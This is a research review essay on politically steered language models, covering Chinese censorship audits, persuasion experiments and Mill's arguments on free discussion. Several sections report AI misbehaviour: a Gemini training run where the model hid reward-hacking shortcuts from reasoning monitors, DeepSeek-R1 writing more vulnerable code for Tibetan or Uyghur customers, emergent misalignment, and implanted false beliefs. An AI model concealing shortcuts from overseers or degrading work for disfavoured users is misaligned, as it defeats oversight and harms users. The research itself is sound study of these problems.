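The best way to find out whether a neutral answer exists is to check each topic separately. Researchers could show panels of Democrats and Republicans several accurate answers on each topic and record how often large majorities of both accept the same one. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did something close to this and found that neutrally prompted answers seemed fairer to users. If both panels accepted a common answer on 25 of 30 topics, a mandate would have a neutral baseline to restore on those 25. On the other five, officials would be choosing a side or inventing a compromise. Independent experts would have to check the answers for accuracy first, or the panels might approve answers that are balanced but wrong.

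Resolving the dispute about truth and political lean requires a training experiment. Developers could train two copies of a model on the same factual material, adding the web's usual mix of political writing to one and equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing writing to the other. They would then train both for truthfulness, as Fulay and colleagues did. If both copies moved left by the same amount, the political mix of the training text could not be the cause. If only the copy trained on the usual mix moved left, that mix would be the likely explanation.

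To find out what the order has done, testers would need to run identical prompts on versions of each model from before and after July 2025, at normal length and with the system prompts that users get. They would also need to test the versions that vendors supply to federal agencies. A change confined to the federal versions would support the government's claim that it is only choosing what to buy. If the public versions changed in the same direction soon after a contract took effect, and models from companies with no federal business did not, critics would have evidence of spillover, which they now lack.

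## What steering does to the rest of the model

Most tests of steered models cover only the questions that the training targeted, but training can also unintentionally change other answers. For example, a developer might train a model to stop saying that discrimination explains most of the gender pay gap, and a user might then ask whether making employers publish salaries would narrow the gap. The answer depends partly on how often employers pay women less for the same work. The model will forecast badly if it ignores such unequal pay, but if it takes it into account, it may contradict its own answer about what causes the gap.

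Mill's point about dead dogma raises a related worry, that a model will repeat the approved view without grounds and without responding sensibly to objections. Testers can check for this without settling whether models have beliefs. They can examine whether a model's reasons support its answer, whether it applies the answer consistently, and what kinds of argument change that answer.

### China's content rules

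China has gone furthest in requiring models to avoid conclusions. Since August 2023, its rules for generative AI have required providers to uphold "core socialist values" and banned content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. Companies do the filtering themselves, and the Cyberspace Administration of China audits their models' responses to politically sensitive questions (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). It can fine or close a company that does not comply.

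Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five foreign ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while no foreign model refused more than 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, meaning they missed the key facts, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

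Two results suggest that the Chinese models were deliberately restricted, rather than just trained on text that had already been censored. Switching to English changed each model's refusal rate by much less than the gap between Chinese and foreign models, and that gap was narrower on 30 less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu stress, however, that their study can't prove that the rules caused the gap.

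Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined the restrictions more closely in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* by changing one detail of a request at a time. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They were also more likely to refuse help with organizing people than help with expressing opinions, even when the planned activity was peaceful and supported the government. Chinese censors have similarly tolerated much criticism on social media while removing posts that could lead to collective action.

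However, the models' restrictions were broader than the censors' own. The models sometimes refused criticism that called for no action, even though they could distinguish criticism from organizing. Liu and colleagues plausibly suggest that a company takes a risk by leaving forbidden content available, so refusing too much is safer than copying the state's finer distinctions. Critics of the US rules predict over-avoidance for the same reason, though China's penalties are much harsher.

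Avoidance of this kind can also look like a safety feature. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models assist with information operations, included 50 factual claims critical of China, including that its military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Models from two Chinese labs had low compliance rates, partly because of political censorship. Claude Opus 5 was also cautious, but it complied with 83% of requests involving these claims and 70% of benign political requests, so its caution was not specific to criticism of China.

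### What DeepSeek-R1 left out

Refusals are the easiest part of censorship to see. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for what DeepSeek-R1 omitted when it did answer. R1 shows users its reasoning before its final answer. In February and March 2025, the researchers asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles that Chinese authorities have suppressed. For comparison, they added 20 topics unlikely to trigger censorship, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

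They counted how many of the words in each topic appeared in the reasoning, and how many appeared in the answer:

relevance score = (topic words in the answer / topic words in the reasoning) × 100

If the topic were "air pollution protest" and the reasoning used all three words, an answer that used only "air" and "pollution" would score 67, and an answer that used none of them would score zero.

R1 gave neither reasoning nor an answer on 12 topics (1.9%). On six times as many, 72 (11.1%), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer scored zero. This count excludes partial omissions, like the missing protest in the example. It also isn't comparable with Pan and Xu's refusal rate, because a polite refusal that followed some reasoning would count as an omission here.

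The omissions were most common on law, politics and history. R1 had none on the 20 comparison topics, but a model that dropped 11% of topics at random would have nearly a 10% chance of the same result. R1 also had none on the 37 topics on science, technology, the environment and rural life, which is better evidence that the censorship was selective, because the random model would have only about a 1% chance of that.

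Qiu and colleagues then tried to estimate what R1 would have output without interference. They gave its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, and compared V3's answer with R1's. On 52 topics about specific events, V3 used the word "transparency" and R1 did not. On more general topics, R1 more often used "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the Communist Party's newspaper.

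This second comparison is less convincing. Two models will phrase the same notes differently, and R1 also tended to leave out V3's words "dimension" and "core", which a censor would have no reason to remove. V3 may also avoid the same subjects as R1, since both come from the same company. A model from another developer would have made a better comparison.

### The facts are still in the model

Training a model to avoid a subject doesn't necessarily erase what the model has learned about it. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models often gave false answers about Tiananmen, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, but sometimes answered correctly. The researchers chose 90 questions because the larger model did badly on them,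 so the results don't measure how often Qwen misleads people in ordinary use.

The censored models gave more truthful answers when the researchers first showed them 16 correct answers to unrelated questions, or had them continue a document instead of using the usual chat format. Extra training on honest answers about other subjects also helped, but no method removed every falsehood. When asked to judge its own answers, a censored model identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did.

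This is reassuring about nearby reasoning, because the model still has the information that reasoning requires, but it is less reassuring about dead dogma. The believers Mill described sincerely held a belief whose grounds they had forgotten, whereas Qwen can state an approved answer and then classify it as false.

Restrictions in a model's weights can also spread to other models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Naseh and colleagues, who found that R1's avoidance persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on its answers. The restrictions may not transfer fully, though. Casademunt and colleagues left one of those smaller models out of their study because it produced far fewer falsehoods than R1. Its developers had started from Meta's uncensored Llama, which may explain the difference.

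### Weaker code for politically sensitive customers

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested whether political training affects work unrelated to politics. CrowdStrike gave 50 programming tasks to R1 and varied only the system prompt, which told R1 whom the code was for. When the prompt named no customer, 19% of the code was vulnerable to attack. When the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% was vulnerable, a relative increase of 43%.

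In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a website involving Uyghurs. The site had a working sign-up form and an administrators' page, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and read users' data. A football fan club's website also had flaws, but they were much milder.

The Tibet figure alone proves little. CrowdStrike ran each task five times per scenario, which gives 250 answers for each scenario. On a simple calculation, a gap of 8.2 percentage points would arise by chance between two samples of that size about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike tried 120 scenarios besides the baseline, so it should have found three or four gaps that large even if the customer made no difference. The pattern across groups is more persuasive, since the code was significantly worse for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all obvious targets of Chinese censorship.

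R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. In some of these cases, it wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning, including pieces of code, and then replied that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike ran the raw model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so this behavior must come from the weights.

### How narrow training can spread

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write bad code for Tibetans. It guessed that political training had taught R1 to associate certain names with something bad, and that R1 behaved badly when those names appeared. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation. It borrowed the idea from research on emergent misalignment, which found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many others.

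In the original experiment, reported in February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant put security holes into a user's code without saying so. The examples contained only programming. On a set of selected questions about other subjects, the original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers, but the trained model gave them about a fifth of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans.

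The researchers also trained a copy on the same insecure code, but in examples where the user requested it for a computer security class. That model showed no such effect. The two sets of examples implied different motives for the assistant, and the motive seems to be what spread to other subjects.

If the same thing happens with political conclusions, the reasons a model can infer from its training may matter as much as the conclusion. Examples that reject an explanation of the pay gap and give good evidence against it might teach a model to follow evidence, but if everything else the model has read supports that explanation, it might learn to say whatever the people in charge want. Nobody has demonstrated this. Betley and colleagues trained their model to harm its users, which is much more extreme than a developer preferring one economic explanation to another.

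### Implanted facts

Developers can change what a model treats as true more thoroughly than Chinese developers seem to have done. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues trained models on large numbers of artificial documents that treated a false claim as true. They then checked whether a model used the claim in estimates several steps removed from it, kept to it when someone challenged it, and represented it internally the way it represented real knowledge.

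After training on documents, the claims often passed all three tests. Editing a few of the model's internal numbers or telling the model to accept the claim worked much less well. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were fragile even after training on documents.

These models could defend and apply the claims, so they did not hold them as dead dogma. If a claim is false, this may be worse than dead dogma. A developer who wrote thousands of artificial articles saying that discrimination has no effect on pay might get a model that forecasts, with plausible reasons, that publishing salaries would change nothing. A careful user can notice when shallow steering makes a model contradict itself, but deeper steering makes the model's answers consistent by spreading the error to related questions.

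The experiment tested claims of fact, so it does not show that developers can implant a value judgment as deeply. But how much of the pay gap discrimination explains is mostly a factual question. A large or small share would fit well enough with the rest of a model's training text, so either answer is probably easier to implant than a new law of gravity. When the claim is true, training a model on documents that explain it is hard to distinguish from teaching.

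### A penalty that reached the reasoning

A developer who dislikes a model's conclusion might be tempted to train its written reasoning as well as its answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google that shows the danger. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get a high score without doing the task as intended, such as rewriting a test so that faulty code passes.

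Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, which was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

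If shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and those the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Qiu and colleagues could find R1's omissions only because its reasoning still mentioned the forbidden topics. If DeepSeek had also penalized the reasoning for mentioning them, R1 might have done better in their audit while leaving out just as much.

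The comparison is limited because shortcuts raise a model's score, so training encourages the model to keep taking them and to hide them. Attributing the pay gap to discrimination doesn't raise the score once raters mark it down, and a penalty might remove the conclusion from the model's reasoning altogether. Auditors who compared the reasoning with the answer would then find no omission, even if the evidence supported the conclusion.

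### Open to argument, or easily led?

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) built *MILLSTONE*, a test inspired by *On Liberty*, to measure how far arguments can shift a model's position. They used 107 disputed questions from Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon website, ranging from gun control to whether golf is a sport, and about 1,000 arguments written by people. They asked each model to choose a side, first with no arguments and then after it had read arguments that were all on one side, three to one, or evenly balanced. They ran the full test on five models and gave four others only ten questions on which the first five strongly disagreed.

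All nine models changed their positions on many questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It always favored removal after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, in every answer after reading only criticism of it. Adding one argument for the law cut opposition to 6.7% of answers.

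The models were therefore not closed to argument, at least on questions like these. But Mill also thought that someone who holds a dead dogma may drop it at the first plausible objection. A model that goes from 100% to 6.7% after one argument resembles that person. Triedman and Shmatikov say that there is no correct level of open-mindedness and that their score also measures how easily someone could manipulate a model.

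The test can't distinguish a model that weighs arguments from one that agrees with whatever it has just read. To tell them apart, testers would need to give the model good and bad arguments for the same side and see whether the good ones shift its position more. To find out what steering contributes, they would also need to compare versions of the same model with and without political training.

Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time, and Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained it not to share its political views. The refusals disappeared once the prompt included any arguments, even balanced ones. This training seems to have affected how the model responds to a bare request for its opinion, without making the subject off limits.

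### Asking a model whether it is conscious

Steering can also destroy evidence when the question is about the model itself, because the model's answers might be among the few kinds of evidence available. By contrast, a model that denies that discrimination affects pay may mislead its users, but economists lose no evidence, because they never relied on a model's answers to study pay.

Take a researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain model is conscious. Suppose that, without any steering, a conscious model would say it was conscious 60% of the time and an unconscious one 30% of the time. If the model says yes, the probability rises to

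(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 0.18

If a model has a 10% probability of being conscious, and its developer has trained it to say "no" 99% of the time when asked, whether or not it is conscious, then either answer leaves the probability at 10%. Training the model to say "yes" regardless would make its answers just as uninformative. These numbers are invented, but whenever training makes an answer equally likely whether or not the model is conscious, that answer is not evidence either way.

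Unsteered answers might be weak evidence too. Models are trained on text by people, who are conscious and often write about it, so an unconscious model could describe an inner life convincingly. In 2023 Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed training models to answer questions about themselves that researchers can check, then testing how they answer questions about consciousness, on which they would have had no direct training. The results would be much harder to interpret if a developer had already trained the model to give a particular answer about consciousness.

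Anthropic takes a similar view in its constitution. The company says it could train Claude to confidently deny having moral status, but it does not think the evidence supports such confidence. It also does not treat Claude's statements about consciousness as evidence, because they have roots in Claude's training data, which includes the constitution. Researchers can still study how a model works inside, so steering its answers removes only one source of evidence.

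### When steering stays narrow

Several results suggest that developers can change one kind of answer without harming the rest. R1 wrote good code for most customers, and Qiu and colleagues found no omissions on science and technology. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model knew much less about that subject and did about as well as before on others. This shows that a filter's effects can stay within its subject, although this filter removed dangerous knowledge rather than a disfavored conclusion.

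The closest thing to a test on political answers involved removing steering rather than adding it. In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity found that the new model performed on par with the original in mathematics and reasoning. R1's political training therefore had little to do with its general ability, and Perplexity could reverse much of it without training a new model from scratch.

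However, standard tests of ability mostly cover subjects like mathematics, which have little to do with Chinese politics. Any damage is more likely to affect answers to closely related questions, such as how publishing salaries would affect the pay gap. A developer could write a few hundred such questions before steering a model, then have economists grade its answers from before and after without knowing which version produced them.

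## Whether steered models change what people believe and understand

A developer who trains a chatbot to omit one explanation of the pay gap does little harm if users ignore its answers or check them. Mill's fallibility argument therefore matters more if slanted answers change people's opinions, and his argument about dead dogma matters more if people who receive settled answers lose sight of the reasons for them. Researchers have run many experiments on the first effect but few on the second.

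### Chatbots with instructions to take a side

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) at the University of Washington gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made it liberal for some participants, conservative for others and neutral for the rest. Participants gave their opinions on obscure topics, such as covenant marriage (a type of marriage that is harder to end), before and after using the chatbot to learn about them. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times (e^0.98) the odds of a larger shift to the right as Democrats who used the neutral one. On topics that liberals usually support, they had about 4.2 times (e^1.44) the odds.

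Participants also played a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. After consulting the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. The experiment was small, used an old model and measured only immediate effects, but the slanted chatbots moved people away from their own party's usual position.

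Two much larger projects appeared in December 2025. One of them, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*), reported on 76,977 British adults who discussed one of 707 political issues with a model instructed to persuade them. The average shift was about 9 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so people who read only one answer probably change their views less.

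Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to fill their arguments with facts and evidence. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims. David Rand, who worked on both projects, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth."

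In the other project, published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans chat with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. Rand told *Scientific American* that the effect was not huge but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads.

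### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In the *Science* and *Nature* experiments, participants set out to discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose their own subjects. They built a chatbot with the usual features and paid 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants kept an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

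Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If opinions follow a bell curve, the hidden persuasion would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 51st, and the open conversation would move them to the 64th.

One reason is that the hidden persuasion was rare. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention of it. Even for people it did reach, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark in a conversation about something else is easy to ignore. Users also rated this chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

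This is reassuring about propaganda that a company slips into unrelated conversations, but less so about the pay gap. A developer who trains a model to avoid a conclusion changes the answers people get when they ask about that subject, and though they may seldom ask, they are paying attention when they do.

### Leaving things out

A model can avoid a conclusion by leaving it out, without arguing for anything else. Researchers have measured the effects of such omissions far less than those of persuasion, and the closest experiments mix omission with other changes.

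In one of these, a side test before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid 2,922 participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a balanced account of social media's pros and cons or a more positive one. The positive account moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion. Besides saying less about social media's harms, the positive chatbot may have praised it more warmly, so we cannot tell from this test how much of the shift came from the omissions.

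Models can also shift opinions without being instructed to. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's account and others read one by GPT-4o. The model's summaries were factually accurate, but their readers gave answers 0.10 points more liberal on a five-point scale (0.14 standard deviations) than Wikipedia's readers did. Summaries that the researchers deliberately gave a liberal slant shifted answers by 0.21 points, about twice as much. The study covered only two events, and Wikipedia's account can't be assumed to be neutral.

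In both experiments, much of the influence probably came from emphasis. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in the persuasive techniques their chatbots used, but the conservative one focused on safety and veterans, and the liberal one on fairness. Emphasis in summaries can also influence shoppers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summary made the review sound more positive.

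The clearest evidence on omission comes from a 1978 study, long before chatbots. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. With the full diagram, people assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes from the diagram, that share should have risen to about 47%, but people put it at only 14%. They had accounted for roughly a sixth of what was missing and attributed the rest to the causes they could still see. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

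If chatbot users behave similarly, someone who reads an answer about the pay gap that omits discrimination will overestimate how much of the gap comes from occupation and hours, in addition to learning nothing about discrimination.

Researchers could test this cheaply by giving one group a full answer about the pay gap, a second group the same answer without the paragraph on discrimination, and a third group an answer stating that discrimination explains almost nothing. Participants would then estimate how much each cause contributes to the gap. If leaving out the paragraph shifted estimates nearly as much as the denial did, developers and regulators would have to treat omissions as seriously as false statements.

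### How long the shifts last

Persuasion fades, but not completely. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month after the conversations in their first experiment. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect remained in the election experiments. More of the shift on social media lasted, with 60% remaining after three weeks.

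If someone uses the same chatbot for years, its effects on their beliefs could accumulate, because each conversation could influence them before the effect of the last has faded. Velez and colleagues looked for this accumulation in weekly surveys and found no clear sign of it. However, their participants encountered so few arguments about basic income that the surveys provide little evidence about subjects on which a user often seeks advice.

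### Whether it helps to know

The US rules rely heavily on disclosure, which protects users only if knowing about a slant weakens its effect. Just over half of the people who used a biased chatbot in Fisher's experiment recognized the bias, and their views shifted about as much as the views of those who did not. The researchers did not control who noticed, so this is only a correlation. Participants in the *Nature* experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, but their views still shifted.

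Experiments that randomly assign a warning give a more hopeful result. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a persuasive chatbot. Their opinions shifted by 12.6 points with no notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. The label made no difference because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

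In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found a similar reduction (48%) across two experiments with 3,208 Americans. They warned participants only that developers or others can prompt models to persuade and that models may present information selectively. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue did not help significantly more.

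Warnings may not stop AI writing assistants from changing people's opinions. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, a beSpacific post that includes the study's abstract, describes an experiment in which participants' opinions moved toward those in a writing assistant's suggestions. Warning participants before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift. Perhaps people find it harder to discount an argument once they have put it in their own essay.

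These results support showing users a notice that describes what the developer has done, rather than documenting it only for the agency buying the model. A specific notice would be especially useful when a model leaves out an explanation, because a user who learns that the model avoids attributing pay differences to discrimination also learns that discrimination is a possible explanation and can look it up.

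### Answers without reasons

Mill's worry about dead dogma applies even when the model's answer is right. A user may accept that the adjusted pay gap is smaller than the raw one without being able to explain the adjustment or defend it against an objection. No experiment seems to have tested this directly on a disputed political question, but studies of learning offer some evidence.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students without one, but 17% lower in a later exam, when no one had a chatbot. Another group, whose version gave teacher-designed hints instead of full answers, did even better in practice, and the harm in the exam largely disappeared. The harm came from receiving answers the students had not worked out,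 rather than from using AI as such.

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared chatbots with web search in seven experiments involving more than 10,000 participants. People learned about an everyday subject, such as planting a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who read an AI summary wrote sparser and less original advice than those who followed links, even when the underlying facts were the same. Being able to advise someone is fairly close to what Mill meant by knowing the grounds of an opinion.

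People can also keep making a model's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute had participants classify images in a simulated medical diagnosis with help from a biased AI system. When the help ended, participants continued to make the system's errors.

People may also become more certain of what they have absorbed. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants who checked factual claims became more certain after reading an AI response, moving toward the ends of the belief scale. That is reasonable if the response gives good evidence, but it would be a mistake if the response were confident and gave no evidence.

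Findings from school exercises and gardening tips may not apply to a topic like the pay gap. A direct test would give some people only a verdict on the pay gap and others the same verdict with the strongest case against it. A week later, both groups would explain the verdict and respond to a new objection. Mill would expect those who had received only the verdict to abandon it more easily.

### Talking people out of false beliefs

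Critics of Mill doubt that argument corrects errors, and conspiracy theories are among their best examples. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had chosen by about 20%, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which such conversations reduced belief by 0.45 standard deviations on average.

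In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two more experiments with 2,193 Americans to find out why this works, removing one possible cause at a time. The effect persisted when they presented the conversation as a debate, cut the responses to about half their length, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade without evidence or factual arguments.

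The model in that version still told people that their theory was false but gave no reasons, much like a model that has learned to recite an approved conclusion. People resisted bare assertion more than evidence, as Mill would have hoped. Participants whose belief had fallen also explained what had persuaded them, and those who had moved further cited factual arguments more. Many could give a reason for their new view, at least immediately afterward.

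The effect also persisted when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, although similar notices halved persuasion on political issues. Costello and colleagues had enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting a halving, so the difference is probably real. A likely explanation is that people sensibly discount a speaker who selects the evidence when there is plenty on both sides, but have less reason to when nearly all of it points one way. If so, disclosure would barely reduce an honest model's persuasiveness when the evidence is overwhelming, but would make a slanted model less persuasive on open questions.

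Even so, AI dialogue does not reliably lead people to the truth. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that other experiments have used chatbots to persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. The researchers in the debunking experiments chose which way the chatbot would push people's beliefs, as does a developer who steers a model.

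### A devil's advocate on request

Mill noted that even the Catholic Church listened to a devil's advocate before declaring someone a saint. He argued that when an important truth has no living opponents, people should invent some and give them the best case that "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up". A chatbot can supply such arguments at any hour and on nearly any subject.

AI models are surely skillful enough to meet Mill's standard for an advocate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to persuade people in text chats about ten British policy questions. The debaters chose positions they expected to argue well and spent about eight paid hours on research. They moved people by 8.3 points, and AI models arguing the same positions moved them by 4.6 points more, largely because the models wrote more, averaging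 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it tied with debaters who had trained against AI.

But a model can change what people believe without representing a view fairly. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter standard, the ideological Turing test. Someone passes if they can state an opponent's position so well that its supporters take them for one of their own. Anthropic's tests of even-handedness come close to this standard, but they use another model to compare the answers rather than people who hold each view.

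Some evidence suggests that models argue some positions less faithfully than others. When Velez's chatbot slipped in remarks against basic income, it often acknowledged the policy's benefits first, while its remarks in favor often skipped the drawbacks. Mill had the same complaint about teachers. In open conversations, however, the chatbot moved supporters of basic income further than opponents (0.42 standard deviations versus 0.22), so it could argue against the policy effectively when its instructions were plain. Accuracy may be the bigger problem, since a view defended with false claims is easy to dismiss once somebody checks them. Vargiu and Nai report that chatbots in the election experiments got their facts wrong more often when they supported right-wing positions.

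A model also cannot be the opponent Mill preferred, who believes a position, argues for it "in earnest" and does their "very utmost" for it. Even if a model has beliefs, it cannot sincerely hold both of the opposing positions it will argue on request. Costello's results suggest that this may matter little for factual questions, because the evidence accounted for most of the persuasive effect whether people thought they were getting information, a debate or an attempt at persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr likewise cite research in which dialogue was about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

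An opponent's sincerity may affect how people think more than which side they end up on. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared sincere dissenters in small groups with people assigned to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters prompted the others to produce more and better solutions. People who believe what they argue also tend to persist, whereas the *MILLSTONE* tests found that models often change position after a single counterargument. A user gets little practice from defeating an opponent that concedes so easily. A user or developer can instruct a model not to concede until it has run out of good replies, which would supply the effort Mill wanted but not the conviction.

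Asking a model for the best case for a conclusion is most necessary when the model has been steered away from that conclusion, but that is also when it works least well. Training a model never to attribute most of the pay gap to discrimination probably also makes it bad at arguing for that explanation. A user who asks for the best case and gets a weak one may reasonably conclude that the explanation itself is weak, and become more confident in the approved answer. Asking a model from another company would expose the problem, unless that company had steered its model the same way.

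## Whether shared models make errors harder to correct

A newspaper columnist who gets the pay gap wrong misleads that newspaper's readers, and a rival can point out the mistake the next morning. When a widely used model gives a wrong answer, the people who might have pointed out the mistake may have asked the same model. The result is correlated error, in which many people or models make mistakes together because they share a source. A shared model also has an advantage, because its developer can correct the answer for every user in one update, but somebody has to notice the mistake first and the developer has to want to correct it.

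### What happens when 20 of 101 people copy a model

The French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known result on group judgment, his jury theorem, in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If everyone has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their judgments are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows and approaches certainty.

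Suppose 101 people judge whether discrimination explains more than half of the adjusted pay gap, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The probability that at least 51 of them are right is

Σ (k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k) ≈ 0.98

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 101.

Now let 20 of them repeat the answer of one model that is also right 60% of the time, while the other 81 still judge independently. If the model is right, the majority needs only 31 of those 81 and will almost certainly get them. If the model is wrong, the majority needs 51 of the 81, which happens about a third of the time. The group's chance of being right is therefore

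0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.33 ≈ 0.73

If 40 people copy the model, 51 of the remaining 61 must answer correctly to outvote the model when it is wrong, which almost never happens. The group is then right about 60% of the time, no more often than one person. A survey of individual accuracy would show no change, because each person is still right 60% of the time.

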